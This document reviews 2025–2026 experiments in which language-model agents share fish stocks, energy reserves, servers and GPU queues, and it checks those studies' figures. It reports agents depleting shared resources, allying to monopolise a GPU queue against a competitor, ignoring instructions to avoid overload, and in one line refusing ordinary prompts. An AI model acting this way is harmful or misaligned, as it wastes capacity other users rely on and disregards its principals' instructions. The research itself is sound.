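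### The universalisation prompt

Universalisation is the moral test of asking "What if everybody does that?" Piatti and colleagues applied it by adding a warning to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival rose by four months, and the average total catch rose by 29 units.

Besides prompting moral reasoning, the sentence states the sustainable amount, so the agents no longer have to calculate it, and it gives all five the same number to settle on. The improvement could therefore come from better forecasting, better coordination or greater concern for the group.

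One replication result suggests that the agents were responding to the number in the prompt. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o agents survived all 12 months without the prompt but caught only 71 of a possible 120 tons each. With the prompt, they caught 116 tons each. A target would make cautious fishers catch more, whereas an appeal to restraint normally wouldn't. Asking the question without giving the number would be a better test of moral reasoning.

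### Replications and newer models

Curvo and colleagues ran only the fishery, three times per setting. Every model they retested passed or failed as it had in the original study. They also tested models that were new at the time. DeepSeek-V3 survived 12 months without the universalisation prompt, while GPT-4o-mini lasted one month without it and 12 with it.

They then mixed these two models. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived every run, because GPT-4o-mini cut its catch once the others had explained the problem. With a second GPT-4o-mini agent in place of a DeepSeek-V3 agent, one run in three survived, and with a third, the lake collapsed in the first month. The agents can't talk until after the first harvest, so the explanation may come too late to prevent a collapse.

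Curvo and colleagues also reworded the game so that the agents share a house and have to remove rubbish before the house becomes unlivable. They describe this as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, yet five of the eight models that had failed the fishery survived every run. If the two games are equally hard, poor calculation can't fully explain those five models' failures with fish. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns removing rubbish but never taking turns fishing, perhaps because their training data includes a lot about household chores.

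*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models in a harsher fishery. Each agent needs 7 tons a round and leaves the game for good if its catch and savings fall short. The lake can supply 50 tons a round, and the five agents together need only 35. In half the runs, agents could also write laws as short programs and vote on them, and the game enforced any law that passed. The table shows how often all five agents survived 12 rounds, with five runs per model and setting.

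| Model | Discussion only | Discussion and laws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% |
| All models | 52.5% | 75% |

The two models that scored zero without laws failed in opposite ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents emptied the lake in under three rounds on average. Mistral Large 3 agents never took more than the lake could replace, but by the end only one or two were left, because the others had caught too little to live on, even though the lake was full.

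Claude Haiku's improvement suggests that it could recognise a sustainable limit but needed a binding rule to keep to it. But the law-writing prompt also describes how the lake regrows, which may have improved the agents' forecasts. The overall gain from laws isn't statistically significant after Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons.

Rehm also ran a version in which the lake shrinks until it can feed only four agents. All five agents survived in 2.5 percent of the runs with laws and in none of the runs without them. Rehm counts a run as a success if nobody starves, even if the group has voted someone out. The agents often drafted laws to remove a member, so they evidently expected the shortage. But across all versions of the game, they passed only 1.6 percent of the removal laws whose preview named someone. The obstacle was a conflict over who should lose, which better forecasting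 wouldn't resolve.

Rehm replaced GovSim's measure of overuse because the published formula counts an agent's catch as overuse only if that catch alone exceeds the sustainable limit for the whole group. GovSim's software may not follow that formula. In Curvo and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each and scored 100 percent for overuse, which makes sense only if the limit was 10 tons per agent. *Kant-Q* (2026), which replays the fishery with simple learning programs instead of language models, also divides the limit by the number of agents.

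The best evidence for a lack of coordination comes from Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*. They had five copies of Qwen3.5-35B play 50 fishery games without discussion. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the lake lasted an average of 46.5 percent of the 12 months. They then told each agent to work out whether the group had to divide the resource, plan a division for everyone, and take the share matching its own label, A0 to A4. With these instructions, the lake lasted 99 percent of the 12 months.

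Asking the agents to predict each other's catches and respond helped less, raising survival to 63 percent. An agent that expects the others to overfish has a reason to take fish before they do. Agents dividing the lake also need to know how much of the stock they can share out. When Yuan and colleagues removed the part of the prompt about whether the agents' claims overlapped, agents split the whole stock instead of the sustainable catch, and average survival across GovSim's three versions dropped from 85 to 58 percent.

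So the same model could preserve the lake without talking or being given the limit. But the prompt also tells each agent to think about the whole group, which could make the agents less selfish as well as better coordinated.

### Strategies written as code

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) motivate their study with a rate-limited API shared by many users' assistants, which don't know each other and can't negotiate. They model this situation with three games. One is a common-pool game, although its stock, unlike a rate limit, can die out.

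In these games, the language model describes a strategy in words and then turns it into a Python program, which plays all 20 rounds. This makes it practical to simulate large groups and lets people inspect a strategy before using it. Willis and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For each game, every model wrote 512 strategies under instructions such as "altruistic" or "prosocial" and 512 under instructions such as "selfish" or "opportunistic".

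In each round of the common-pool game, a player extracts either lightly or heavily. If the stock is S and there are n players, light extraction takes S/(2n) and heavy extraction takes S/n. When m players extract lightly, the amount left is

S′ = S · m/(2n).

The stock then regrows toward its capacity k:

next S = min(S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/k), k).

If everyone extracts lightly from a full stock, S′ is k/2. The regrowth is 2 · (k/2) · (1/2) = k/2, so the stock is full again. If everyone extracts heavily, m and S′ are both 0. The regrowth is a multiple of S′, so it is 0 too, and it stays 0 in every later round even if every player then extracts lightly. The table shows the numbers for four players and a full stock of 16.

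| Heavy users | Left after extraction | Regrowth | Next round's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 6 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single light user is enough to keep the stock alive. A heavy user gets 4 units in the first round instead of 2. As in Hardin's pasture, this reduces its own future harvests less in a larger group. One heavy user among four cuts the next round's stock by 16 percent, but one among 64 cuts it by less than 1 percent.

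Willis and colleagues first had each model's strategies play each other in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Groups with only collective strategies from Claude or GPT did well at every size. When most of the strategies were selfish, both models did worse as the group grew. Gemini did well with four players, whatever the mix of collective and selfish strategies. With 64 players, even its all-collective groups got only halfway up a welfare scale that runs from the worst total reward (0 percent) to the best (100 percent).

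They then simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude, play in groups, and tend to copy users who earned more. The table shows the average result after 2,000 generations. In the public goods game, players can pay into a fund that benefits everyone. In the collective risk game, enough players must contribute to prevent a disaster.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
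|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |

In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games. Groups of four did better in the common-pool and public goods games, probably because some happened to consist entirely of cooperators, who earned a lot and attracted imitators. The label "selfish" covers a wide range of behaviour. In the common-pool game with four players, 41 percent of users ended up with Gemini's selfish strategies, yet welfare was 91 percent.

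The simulation assumes that users can see what others earn and switch freely. The outcome depends on how strongly they copy successful users, but larger groups were at greater risk in the other settings Willis and colleagues tried.

Willis and colleagues vary the instructions directly, so their design can show that selfish instructions do harm, but it can't fully explain why Gemini's collective strategies fail in large groups. Those strategies may forecast badly, since the researchers kept any program that ran, even if its logic was faulty. Or the players may have been unable to coordinate, since they couldn't talk and saw only how many others had held back in the previous round.

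### A shared energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fish stock with a shared reserve of electricity. Four copies of a model each manage a site that produces surplus power by day and needs 10 kWh at night. The surplus covers 7.25 kWh of that need, so together the sites are 11 kWh short each round. The agents can draw on the reserve, which holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full, or cut some of their demand. The electricity grid covers any remaining shortfall, but the agents are instructed to limit their use of it.

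The reserve renews by rS(1 − S/K), where S is its level, K its capacity and r the renewal rate. Renewal is fastest at half capacity, where it equals rK/4, and stops when the reserve is empty. Agents can restart renewal by contributing some of their own surplus, so running out isn't necessarily permanent, unlike in Willis and colleagues' game.

The instructions tell each agent to keep its own electricity supply going and warn that heavy use can reduce future capacity for everyone. Agents can't communicate or see each other's choices, and they don't know that the game lasts 24 rounds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed only the renewal rate between the four main conditions. The table shows the reserve's average shortfall below half capacity, as a fraction of half capacity.

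| Fastest renewal per round | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could renew at least the 11 kWh they needed, and depleted it when it couldn't. At the slowest rate, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. The second half of the game accounted for more than 93 percent of the power that sites had to take from the grid. Yet at the start, the agents could have closed the gap between demand and renewal by each using about 0.46 kWh less per round, under 5 percent of their nightly demand.

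To check that depletion was avoidable, the researchers calculated the policy a planner would choose for all four sites to give the group the best service over time. The planner kept the reserve at or above half capacity in every condition. The researchers also calculated that sites acting only in their own interest would preserve the reserve if they valued each round 5 percent less than the one before. At 10 percent, these sites depleted it about as badly as the language models did, with shortfalls of 0.36 and 0.58 in the two conditions with the slowest renewal.

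Self-interest alone therefore didn't make depletion inevitable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare the models to impatient optimisers, but acknowledge that limited planning, poor understanding of renewal or failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. The calculated sites also have an advantage over the real agents, because the calculation uses the exact renewal rule and adjusts each site's policy to the others'.

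The study didn't test remedies such as communication, caps or a universalisation prompt. It did test more reasoning effort at the slowest renewal rate, which cut Gemini's shortfall from 0.46 to 0.10 but made no significant difference for GPT or Grok, so poor planning was probably part of Gemini's problem. In another test, the researchers sped up renewal but raised demand so that it stayed 20 percent above maximum renewal. All three models still depleted the reserve, with shortfalls of 0.63 to 0.72.

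GPT-5.4 Mini emptied this reserve but never lost an agent in Rehm's ordinary fishery. The model may simply have taken what it needed in both games, rather than showing restraint in the fishery. Taking that much preserves a stock only while the stock can replace it. Its total catch in the fishery was exactly what five agents would take if each caught only the 7 tons it needed. When Rehm shrank the lake so that supply only just matched the agents' needs over the 12 rounds, GPT-5.4 Mini's groups collapsed in every run, even though the agents could talk to each other.

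## How AI agents behave when they share a fixed capacity

The fishery games test whether agents will preserve a stock. A server or rate limit has no stock to preserve, so agents only have to avoid asking for too much at once. Several experiments from 2026 test whether language models can do this without a scheduler.

### The El Farol problem

The economist W. Brian Arthur illustrated the difficulty in 1994 with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. Everyone decides at the same time whether to go. Any forecast that they all share and act on turns out to be wrong, because they all go if they expect a quiet night and all stay home if they expect a crowd.

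Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, model sharing a fixed capacity as a game. In each round, each of N AI agents either requests one of C places or holds back. If more than C agents request a place, the round is an overload. An agent scores +1 if it requests a place and there is no overload, or if it holds back and there is one. Otherwise it scores −1.

Agents that can't communicate can do fairly well by deciding at random whether to send a request. If N agents share capacity for C requests and each sends one with probability C/N, they send C requests on average. With three agents and capacity for one request, that probability is 1/3.

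| Agents requesting | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2/3)³ = 8/27 | Place unused |
| 1 | 3 · (1/3) · (2/3)² = 12/27 | Place used |
| 2 | 3 · (1/3)² · (2/3) = 6/27 | Overload |
| 3 | (1/3)³ = 1/27 | Overload |

If three agents share one place and each independently requests it with probability 1/3, overload (more requests than places) occurs in 7/27 of rounds, or 25.9 percent. With four agents, two places and a request probability of 1/2, it occurs in 5/16 of rounds, or 31.25 percent. Taking turns would avoid both overload and unused places, but the agents would need some way to agree on an order.

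This benchmark is stricter than it looks. The scoring rewards agents for requesting more often, so a group can do much worse than the benchmark even if every agent plays well for itself. Suppose there are three agents and one place, and the other two each request with probability p. An agent that requests wins if neither of the others does, with probability (1 − p)². An agent that holds back wins if both of the others request, with probability p². These probabilities are equal at p = 1/2, so self-interested agents that all used the same probability would settle there and overload the place in half of all rounds. With four agents and two places, the same calculation gives a request probability of about 0.65 and overload in about 57 percent of rounds.

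### Overload with commercial models

Mori and Johnson ran 43 games of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and one or two places. The agents knew how many agents and places there were, and saw how many agents had requested a place in the last five to ten rounds. They couldn't communicate, and each agent's goal was to maximise its own score. Most also had a personality, such as "optimist" or "contrarian".

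With four agents and two places, the large models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds, and the small ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8 percent, compared with 31.25 percent for random choice. Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models reason alike and so make the same choice at the same time. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

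That can't be the whole explanation. An overload takes at least three requests, so a rate of 72.5 percent means the large models made at least 0.725 × 3 = 2.2 requests a round on average, more than the two places available. They asked too often, whether or not they asked at the same moments. The small models' rate is close to the 57 percent expected from self-interested agents. The comparison by size is uncertain because the runs differed in the agents' personalities and in how the researchers added randomness. Mori and Johnson acknowledge this and don't give confidence intervals.

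Personality made a larger difference than model size. The table shows the results for three agents sharing one place, all with the same personality and using large models.

| Agents | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 25% |
| Random, requesting with probability 1/3 | 25.9% |
| Random, requesting with probability 1/2 | 50% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Trend-following | 81% |
| Optimistic | 89% |

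The optimists could get this result without copying each other, because three agents that independently request 80 percent of the time would cause overload in about 90 percent of rounds. The risk-averse agents matched the random benchmark, but a cautious agent may never get a place. When Mori and Johnson sorted all 154 agents by behaviour, the most cautious group requested in 20 percent of rounds. Its members' longest waits for a place averaged 73.5 rounds, and three of them never got one in 100 rounds.

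The researchers sorted the agents into three behavioural groups using a statistical method that they had set to find three. They call the groups "tribes" and compare them to *Lord of the Flies*, which suggests alliances, although the agents couldn't communicate. The groups also partly reflect the instructions. For example, 73 percent of the optimists ended up in the group that requested most.

Two of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. Of the 20 agents in the four-agent experiments with large models, 19 fell into a group of 42. On average, members of that group took part in an overload in only 21 percent of rounds. If the overload rate in those experiments was 72.5 percent, the 20 agents must have taken part in an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds on average. The group's average would then be at least about 24 percent, even if its other 23 members never took part in one. The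 two figures may describe different sets of runs.

### The capacity-to-population ratio

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, used the same scoring with seven agents and one to six places. The models were versions of GPT-2 (released in 2019), Pythia and OPT with 124 million to 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Johnson chose them to represent devices that must run a model without an internet connection.

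The models don't reason about the game or even know its rules. Each decision takes three steps:

1. The model receives a list of recent request counts, such as "3,1,2,4,", and assigns a probability to each possible next number.
2. A program adds up the probabilities of all numbers from 0 to C. This gives q, the predicted chance that demand will fit the capacity.
3. The program makes the agent request with probability dq + (1 − d)(1 − q), where d is the agent's disposition, a number between 0 and 1.

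If q is 0.8, an agent with d = 1 follows the prediction and requests 80 percent of the time, while one with d = 0 goes against it and requests 20 percent. At d = 0.5, the agent requests half the time whatever the model predicts. In the more complex versions, dispositions change over time, and in one version the agents also form groups under a rule Johnson wrote.

When C/N, the ratio of capacity to agents, was below about 0.5, agents that made requests with probability C/N caused the fewest overloads. When it was above about 0.6, the versions with several different models and changing dispositions had almost none. Johnson concludes that this ratio determines whether more sophisticated agents help. For seven electric cars, he would use identical, cheap software if they shared two charging stations, and different models that learn if they shared five.

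There may be a simpler explanation. The seven dispositions start evenly spaced between 0 and 1, so their average is 0.5. If the models all made the same prediction, the average probability of requesting would be exactly 0.5, whatever the capacity. The table compares Johnson's random baseline with seven agents that each toss a fair coin.

| Places | Overload if agents request with probability C/7 | Overload if they request with probability 1/2 |
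|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coin does worse with up to three places and better with four or more, so the results cross near a ratio of 0.5 without any intelligence or learning. With one place, its 94 percent overload is close to the 91.5 percent Johnson found for agents that form groups. He reports that these agents' average demand stayed at around three or four even when more places were available. Their low overload with five charging stations would therefore mean that one or two stations were empty on average.

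Johnson also finds that some agents do well while the system fails. When the resource had room for only one agent, agents that followed their model's predictions and formed groups won 84 percent of rounds. But an agent also wins by holding back during an overload, and 91.5 percent of rounds were overloaded, so most of these wins must have come in rounds when the agent didn't use the resource.

Johnson cites the experiments with commercial models as evidence that his result isn't limited to small models. The experiments give some support to his claim about scarcity, but he and Mori published overload rates only for ratios of one third and one half. Those rates don't show whether larger models do better when capacity is plentiful.

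### Two servers and a late status report

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested much newer models in October 2026. In its main experiment, 16 agents each have one job and four rounds to complete it. In each round, an agent sends its job to server A or server B, or waits. If a server gets more requests than it can handle, a lottery decides which ones succeed, and the other agents can try again in the next round.

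The agents also see a status report that is two rounds out of date. Server B can always complete two jobs a round, while server A fails just before the start and recovers halfway through.

| Round | Jobs A can complete | Jobs A can complete according to the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 |

The report is therefore wrong about A in every round. To use A's capacity in the last two rounds, an agent has to try a server that appears to be down.

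Agents rarely chose A unless they knew that it could recover. In one setting, agents using GPT-6 Luna missed 61 percent of their deadlines. A 69-word explanation of how A might recover reduced this to 7 percent, whereas a reminder of similar length about the existing rules reduced it only to 52 percent. Ezaki and colleagues then fixed the first two rounds so that no agent tried A. Without the explanation, agents using Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never chose A in 1,152 decisions.

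Even with the explanation, the format of the status report strongly affected whether agents tried A. Among Haiku agents, 1 percent tried A when the report was short, but 99 percent did when it gave a separate timestamp for each server and labelled the values as delayed. The same change raised the rate for Luna from 1 to 58 percent.

Telling agents how many requests each server had received could help or hurt. In a test without an outage, all 16 Luna agents first chose server A. The ten whose requests were rejected all switched to B, and the eight still left after that all returned to A. They moved together, like clients that retry without jitter. Without the counts, most of the rejected agents tried A again, and the group finished sooner. When there was an outage, however, the counts could show agents that a request to A had succeeded. Haiku agents given the longer status report, but no explanation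 of the recovery, missed 20 percent of deadlines with the counts and 74 percent without them.

### Nine jobs and eight places

Ezaki and colleagues also studied the last decision on its own. They set the first three rounds by computer, leaving nine jobs and one round. A could complete six jobs and B two. The agents knew that A could recover to a capacity of six, and in the main condition they also saw a record of a successful request to A. They couldn't see each other's choices.

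| Requests to A | Requests to B | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |

One comparison tested five models, each in 24 groups of nine agents that chose between a larger server, A, and a smaller one, B. With Haiku and GPT-6.1 Sol, all nine agents chose A in every group, so A completed six jobs and B completed none. Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 behaved almost identically. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents made the opposite mistake, sending 147 of their 216 requests to B and completing an average of 4.9 jobs per group.

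Choosing A was against an agent's own interest. If the other eight choose A, an agent that joins them has a 6/9 chance of success, while one that chooses B is certain to succeed. Switching to B would have helped both the agent and the group, so this is a coordination failure rather than a conflict of interest.

Not knowing how many others were left doesn't seem to explain the agents' choices. When the researchers told Luna and Haiku agents that nine remained, it made no difference overall. Haiku still chose A every time. Luna moved towards A with the short status report and away from it with the longer one.

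The agents' identical prompts explain much of the failure. Nine copies of a model with the same prompt are equally likely to choose A. If each chooses independently, the best probability of choosing A is about 0.74, which gives an average of 7.4 completed jobs. If all nine always choose A, they complete at most six. A little unpredictability therefore helps identical agents, as in the El Farol problem. Sol and Opus both reasoned before answering, but this didn't vary their choices enough to keep them from crowding onto A.

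Crowding costs nothing when the larger server can do all the work in time. If n jobs remain, the servers' capacities are a and b, and there are h rounds left, the number of jobs lost when everyone chooses A is

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha).

This is 8 − 6 = 2 with nine jobs and one round, 6 − 6 = 0 with six jobs, and 9 − 9 = 0 with nine jobs and two rounds. Haiku's results matched the formula exactly in every setting tested. Agents with hours to spare would therefore lose little from this kind of crowding, but agents with tight deadlines could lose a lot.

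### Different random numbers for different agents

Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. To test whether the number itself or the differences between agents mattered, they gave all nine agents the same number in some groups and nine different numbers in others. Both conditions used the same set of numbers. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of a possible eight, across 24 groups per condition.

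| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Different numbers helped Sol and Gemini a lot, made no significant difference to Luna, and had no effect on Haiku. In a separate test, Opus refused to answer a third of the prompts that contained a number, and its groups completed 5.71 jobs instead of 6.00.

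Sol seems to have used the number as a threshold. In another test, its agents never chose B when their number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. When all nine agents had the same number, they therefore tended to make the same choice. In 17 of 24 groups they all chose A, and in the other seven most of them chose B, which left much of A's capacity unused. Sol's agents chose A almost equally often in both conditions, 160 times out of 216 with shared numbers and 158 with different ones, so the improvement came from spreading the choices within each group.

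Explicit rules worked only for some models. A rule that sent agents with a number below 0.22 to B and left the rest free to choose raised Haiku's average from 6.00 to 7.33 jobs completed, but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25 because many of the free agents also picked B. A rule that assigned every agent to a server averaged 7.46 jobs with Sol and Haiku, which followed it perfectly. The average stayed below eight because the number of agents assigned to each server varied from group to group. A scheduler that sent seven jobs to A and two to B would complete eight every time.

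These results may not hold for real agents, which usually have different tasks and conversations in their prompts. Those differences might spread their choices much as the random numbers did for Sol. Behaviour also varied between test sessions. Without the record of a successful request, Haiku chose A 26 percent of the time in one session and 45 percent in another with the same prompts.

### A GPU queue with priority guarantees

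*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which at least one agent has to lose, unlike the two-server experiment, where all the agents could gain from a better plan. Three agents, A, B and C, share one GPU, and each has a job with a six-hour first stage and a four-hour second stage. The GPU costs $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour after that. Each agent starts with $180, just enough for the first stage at the lower rate, and earns $500 for completing that stage.

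An agent that finishes a stage goes to the back of the queue. It can also use a "guarantee" to move one other agent to the front. The agents are instructed to maximise their own profit.

An agent can finish a job only by using the cheap hours, because the second stage costs $600 at the higher price, more than any agent can have. Two full jobs take up all 20 cheap hours, so at least one agent must fail. The table follows from these rules.

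| Use of guarantees | Stages completed in the cheap hours | Jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | First stages of A, B and C | 0 |
| A and C keep guaranteeing each other | Both stages of A and C | 2 |
| A and C stop after one exchange | Both stages of A, first stage of C | 1 |

In four of six trials, A used its first guarantee to put C ahead of B. It never guaranteed B, which was already next in line. C moved A to the front in four trials and moved B to the front in two. A sometimes said it was making an ally, and sometimes that it was unsettling its competitors at no cost to itself. When guarantees were free, the alliance between A and C tended to last until both had finished. When each guarantee cost $80, the alliance tended to end once A had finished.

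Huang and colleagues call this priority monopolisation. They count a run as a failure if some agents use up the cheap hours and another can't finish its job. The fee reduced the problem by that measure, but it also cut the number of finished jobs from two to one. An ordinary queue would have finished none. The alliance was unfair to B, but it made the best possible use of the GPU. Choosing two of the three agents by lottery and letting them finish would be fairer and produce the same output.

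Six trials, split between two fee levels, are too few to show how often such alliances form. They do show that agents can use a priority rule against a competitor without being told to cooperate with each other.

### Five services on one server

Huang and colleagues' other experiment has five agents that provide image, text, video, code and voice services from one server. The server can supply 20 teraflops of computation per round, and each agent asks for between 2 and 8. If the requests add up to 20 or less, all agents get what they asked for. If the total, X, is higher, each agent gets its request multiplied by (20/X)².

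Under this rule, overload reduces the total amount the agents receive. If all five agents ask for 8, the total is 40 and each receives 8 × (20/40)² = 2, so half of the server's capacity is wasted. If they all ask for 4, each gets 4. The table shows how much one agent receives, given its own request and the others' requests.

| Agent's request | Others ask for 4 each | Others ask for 8 each |
|---|---|---|
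| 4 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 2.0 |

Asking for 8 is better for the agent whatever the others do within the permitted range. Unlike the choice between two servers, this is a real conflict between the agent's interest and the group's, at least for agents that care only about their own share.

The researchers tested three prompts, running each one three times for five rounds. The first told agents to put their own task first and avoiding overload second, the second reversed that order, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. Overload was worst under the first prompt, and the other two reduced it but did not eliminate it. Some agents kept their requests high even after reports at the end of each round showed them how much everyone's allocation had shrunk.

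The failure of the second prompt is the most informative because it shows that a selfish instruction can't be the only cause of failure. Agents whose first goal is to avoid overload have no reason to hold out for a larger share, and asking for 4 each would have met that goal. They may have been unable to settle on a division without talking, or may not have followed their instructions closely.

Huang and colleagues call the result a tragedy of the commons, although the server's full 20 units are available again in the next round. The loss within each round also depends on the penalty they chose. If the server reduced all requests proportionally, five agents that asked for 8 units would get 4 each, the same as if they had all asked for 4. The server in the experiment is more like one that wastes work when overloaded.

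### Reports from real use

These are all simulations, and developers' accounts of real use contain much less detail about what the agents did. Anthropic's explanation of its 2025 weekly limits describes the load agents created, but not how they chose when to run or how much to use. The HiveMind incident is closer to the experiments, but its cause is uncertain.

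## Which shared resources the sandbox games represent

A simulated fishery can help developers predict how agents will treat an API quota or a GPU cluster only if overuse has similar consequences in the simulation and in the real resource. This matters because Reid and colleagues recommend testing agents from different organisations together in a simulation before they share a resource. If the consequences differ, developers might reject agents that would use a server well or approve agents that would leave it idle.

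### One comparison over 12 periods

Suppose a group of users draws on one of three supplies for 12 periods. The fishery starts with 100 units, and the remaining stock doubles after each period, up to a maximum of 100. The token bucket also starts with 100 units, but it gains 50 after each period, up to the same maximum. The budget starts with 600 units and never refills.

The comparison assumes that users take what they want at the start of each period, or everything left if there isn't enough, and that the supply renews at the end. It also assumes that refused requests use up nothing and users don't resend them, that every unit is equally valuable whenever someone uses it, and that the budget doesn't reset during the 12 periods. The table shows how much the group gets in total if it wants 100, 60 or 50 units a period.

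| Supply | 100 wanted each period | 60 wanted | 50 wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 100, empty after period 1 | 160, empty after period 3 | 600 |
| Token bucket | 650 | 650 | 600 |
| Budget | 600, empty after period 6 | 600, empty after period 10 | 600, empty after period 12 |

Heavy use reduces the fishers' catch by five sixths, and trying to take only 10 units too many reduces it by almost as much. With the token bucket, heavy users get 50 units more than restrained ones because they use the stored credits that the others leave unused. They gain these 50 units only once, so over 120 periods heavy users would get 6,050 units and restrained users 6,000, while the heavy fishers would still have only their original 100.

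If the group had exactly 600 units of work to do, heavy users of the bucket would finish in period 11 instead of period 12. Heavy fishers would never finish. Heavy users of the budget would finish in half the time but have nothing left for urgent work that came up in the second half.

The results differ because stock left in a depleted fishery doubles by the next period, while unused credits or dollars never grow.

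### How the supplies differ in other respects

Renewal isn't the only difference between a lake and a quota. The table compares GovSim's fishery with the four supplies that agents use.

| | Fishery | Token bucket | Monthly budget | Provider's pool | GPU cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | Depends on the fish left | Constant, up to a maximum | Full reset each month | Constant in the short run | Constant |
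| Effect of overuse | Smaller catches, then none | Refusals and delay | No service until the reset | Refusals and slower answers | Longer queues |
| Value of restraint | More fish later | Credits for others, if the bucket has room | Money for others until the reset | Helps only if others are waiting | Helps only if others are waiting |
| Enforcement | None | Automatic refusal | Automatic stop | Provider decides whom to slow or refuse | Scheduler decides which jobs start |
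| Visibility of others | Everyone's catch, after the harvest | Total remaining | Total spent | Almost none | Often the job queue |
| Communication | Discussion every month | Only if the owner arranges it | Only if the owner arranges it | None between customers | Possible between users |
| Ownership | Five fishers, no owner | One account holder | One account holder | One provider, many customers | One organisation, many users |

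The provider's pool is most like a fishery in that it has many users with separate interests, but overuse doesn't shrink its capacity. The budget can run out like a fish stock, but it usually has a single owner who can divide it. An experiment can therefore represent the relationship between the agents accurately but not the resource, or the reverse.

In the game used by Willis and colleagues, the anonymous players resemble customers of a single provider, but the stock can die out.

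### The case for the fishery model

The fishery model is most convincing when agents have many owners and overuse harms all of them. Willis and colleagues point out that such agents act too fast and too often for users to approve each decision, so users can choose only a general policy, and a policy of holding back mostly benefits strangers. Reid and colleagues add that agents may take more when they see others overusing a resource. Considerate owners would then come under pressure to stop holding back.

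Willis and colleagues cite a real case in which crawlers collecting training data for language models competed to download material from small code-hosting websites. Their combined traffic accidentally took some of the sites down. A public website often has no accounts among which to divide its capacity, so this case is closer to Hardin's open pasture than an API with keys and limits is.

The resemblance is even stronger if a provider tightens its limits after heavy use, as Anthropic did for subscribers in August 2025. Suppose the provider in the 12-period comparison responds to a heavy first period by permanently cutting the refill from 50 units to 25. The heavy users then get 100 + 11 × 25 = 375 units, compared with 600 for a group that held back and avoided the cut. Even a cut to 45 would leave them with 595. But in a large pool, one customer's use has little effect on whether the provider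 makes the cut, so each customer still has a reason to take as much as it can.

In the energy reserve designed by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, heavy use similarly drains the reserve and reduces how much energy it can hold later. They argue that the same problem can arise with compute capacity and rate-limited infrastructure "whose present use changes later availability". Their argument is sound for systems that meet this condition, but ordinary rate limits don't meet it.

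Some strategies could be useful on both kinds of resource. Willis and colleagues inspected the strategies that models wrote for their common-pool game, and most seemed to depend on how much stock was left rather than on what the other players did. An agent that slows down when little remains would also avoid refusals under a token bucket, although slowing down would give the bucket time to refill rather than protect its ability to refill.

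### The case against it

On most shared compute, overuse causes delay, and an agent that can wait a minute may lose nothing else.

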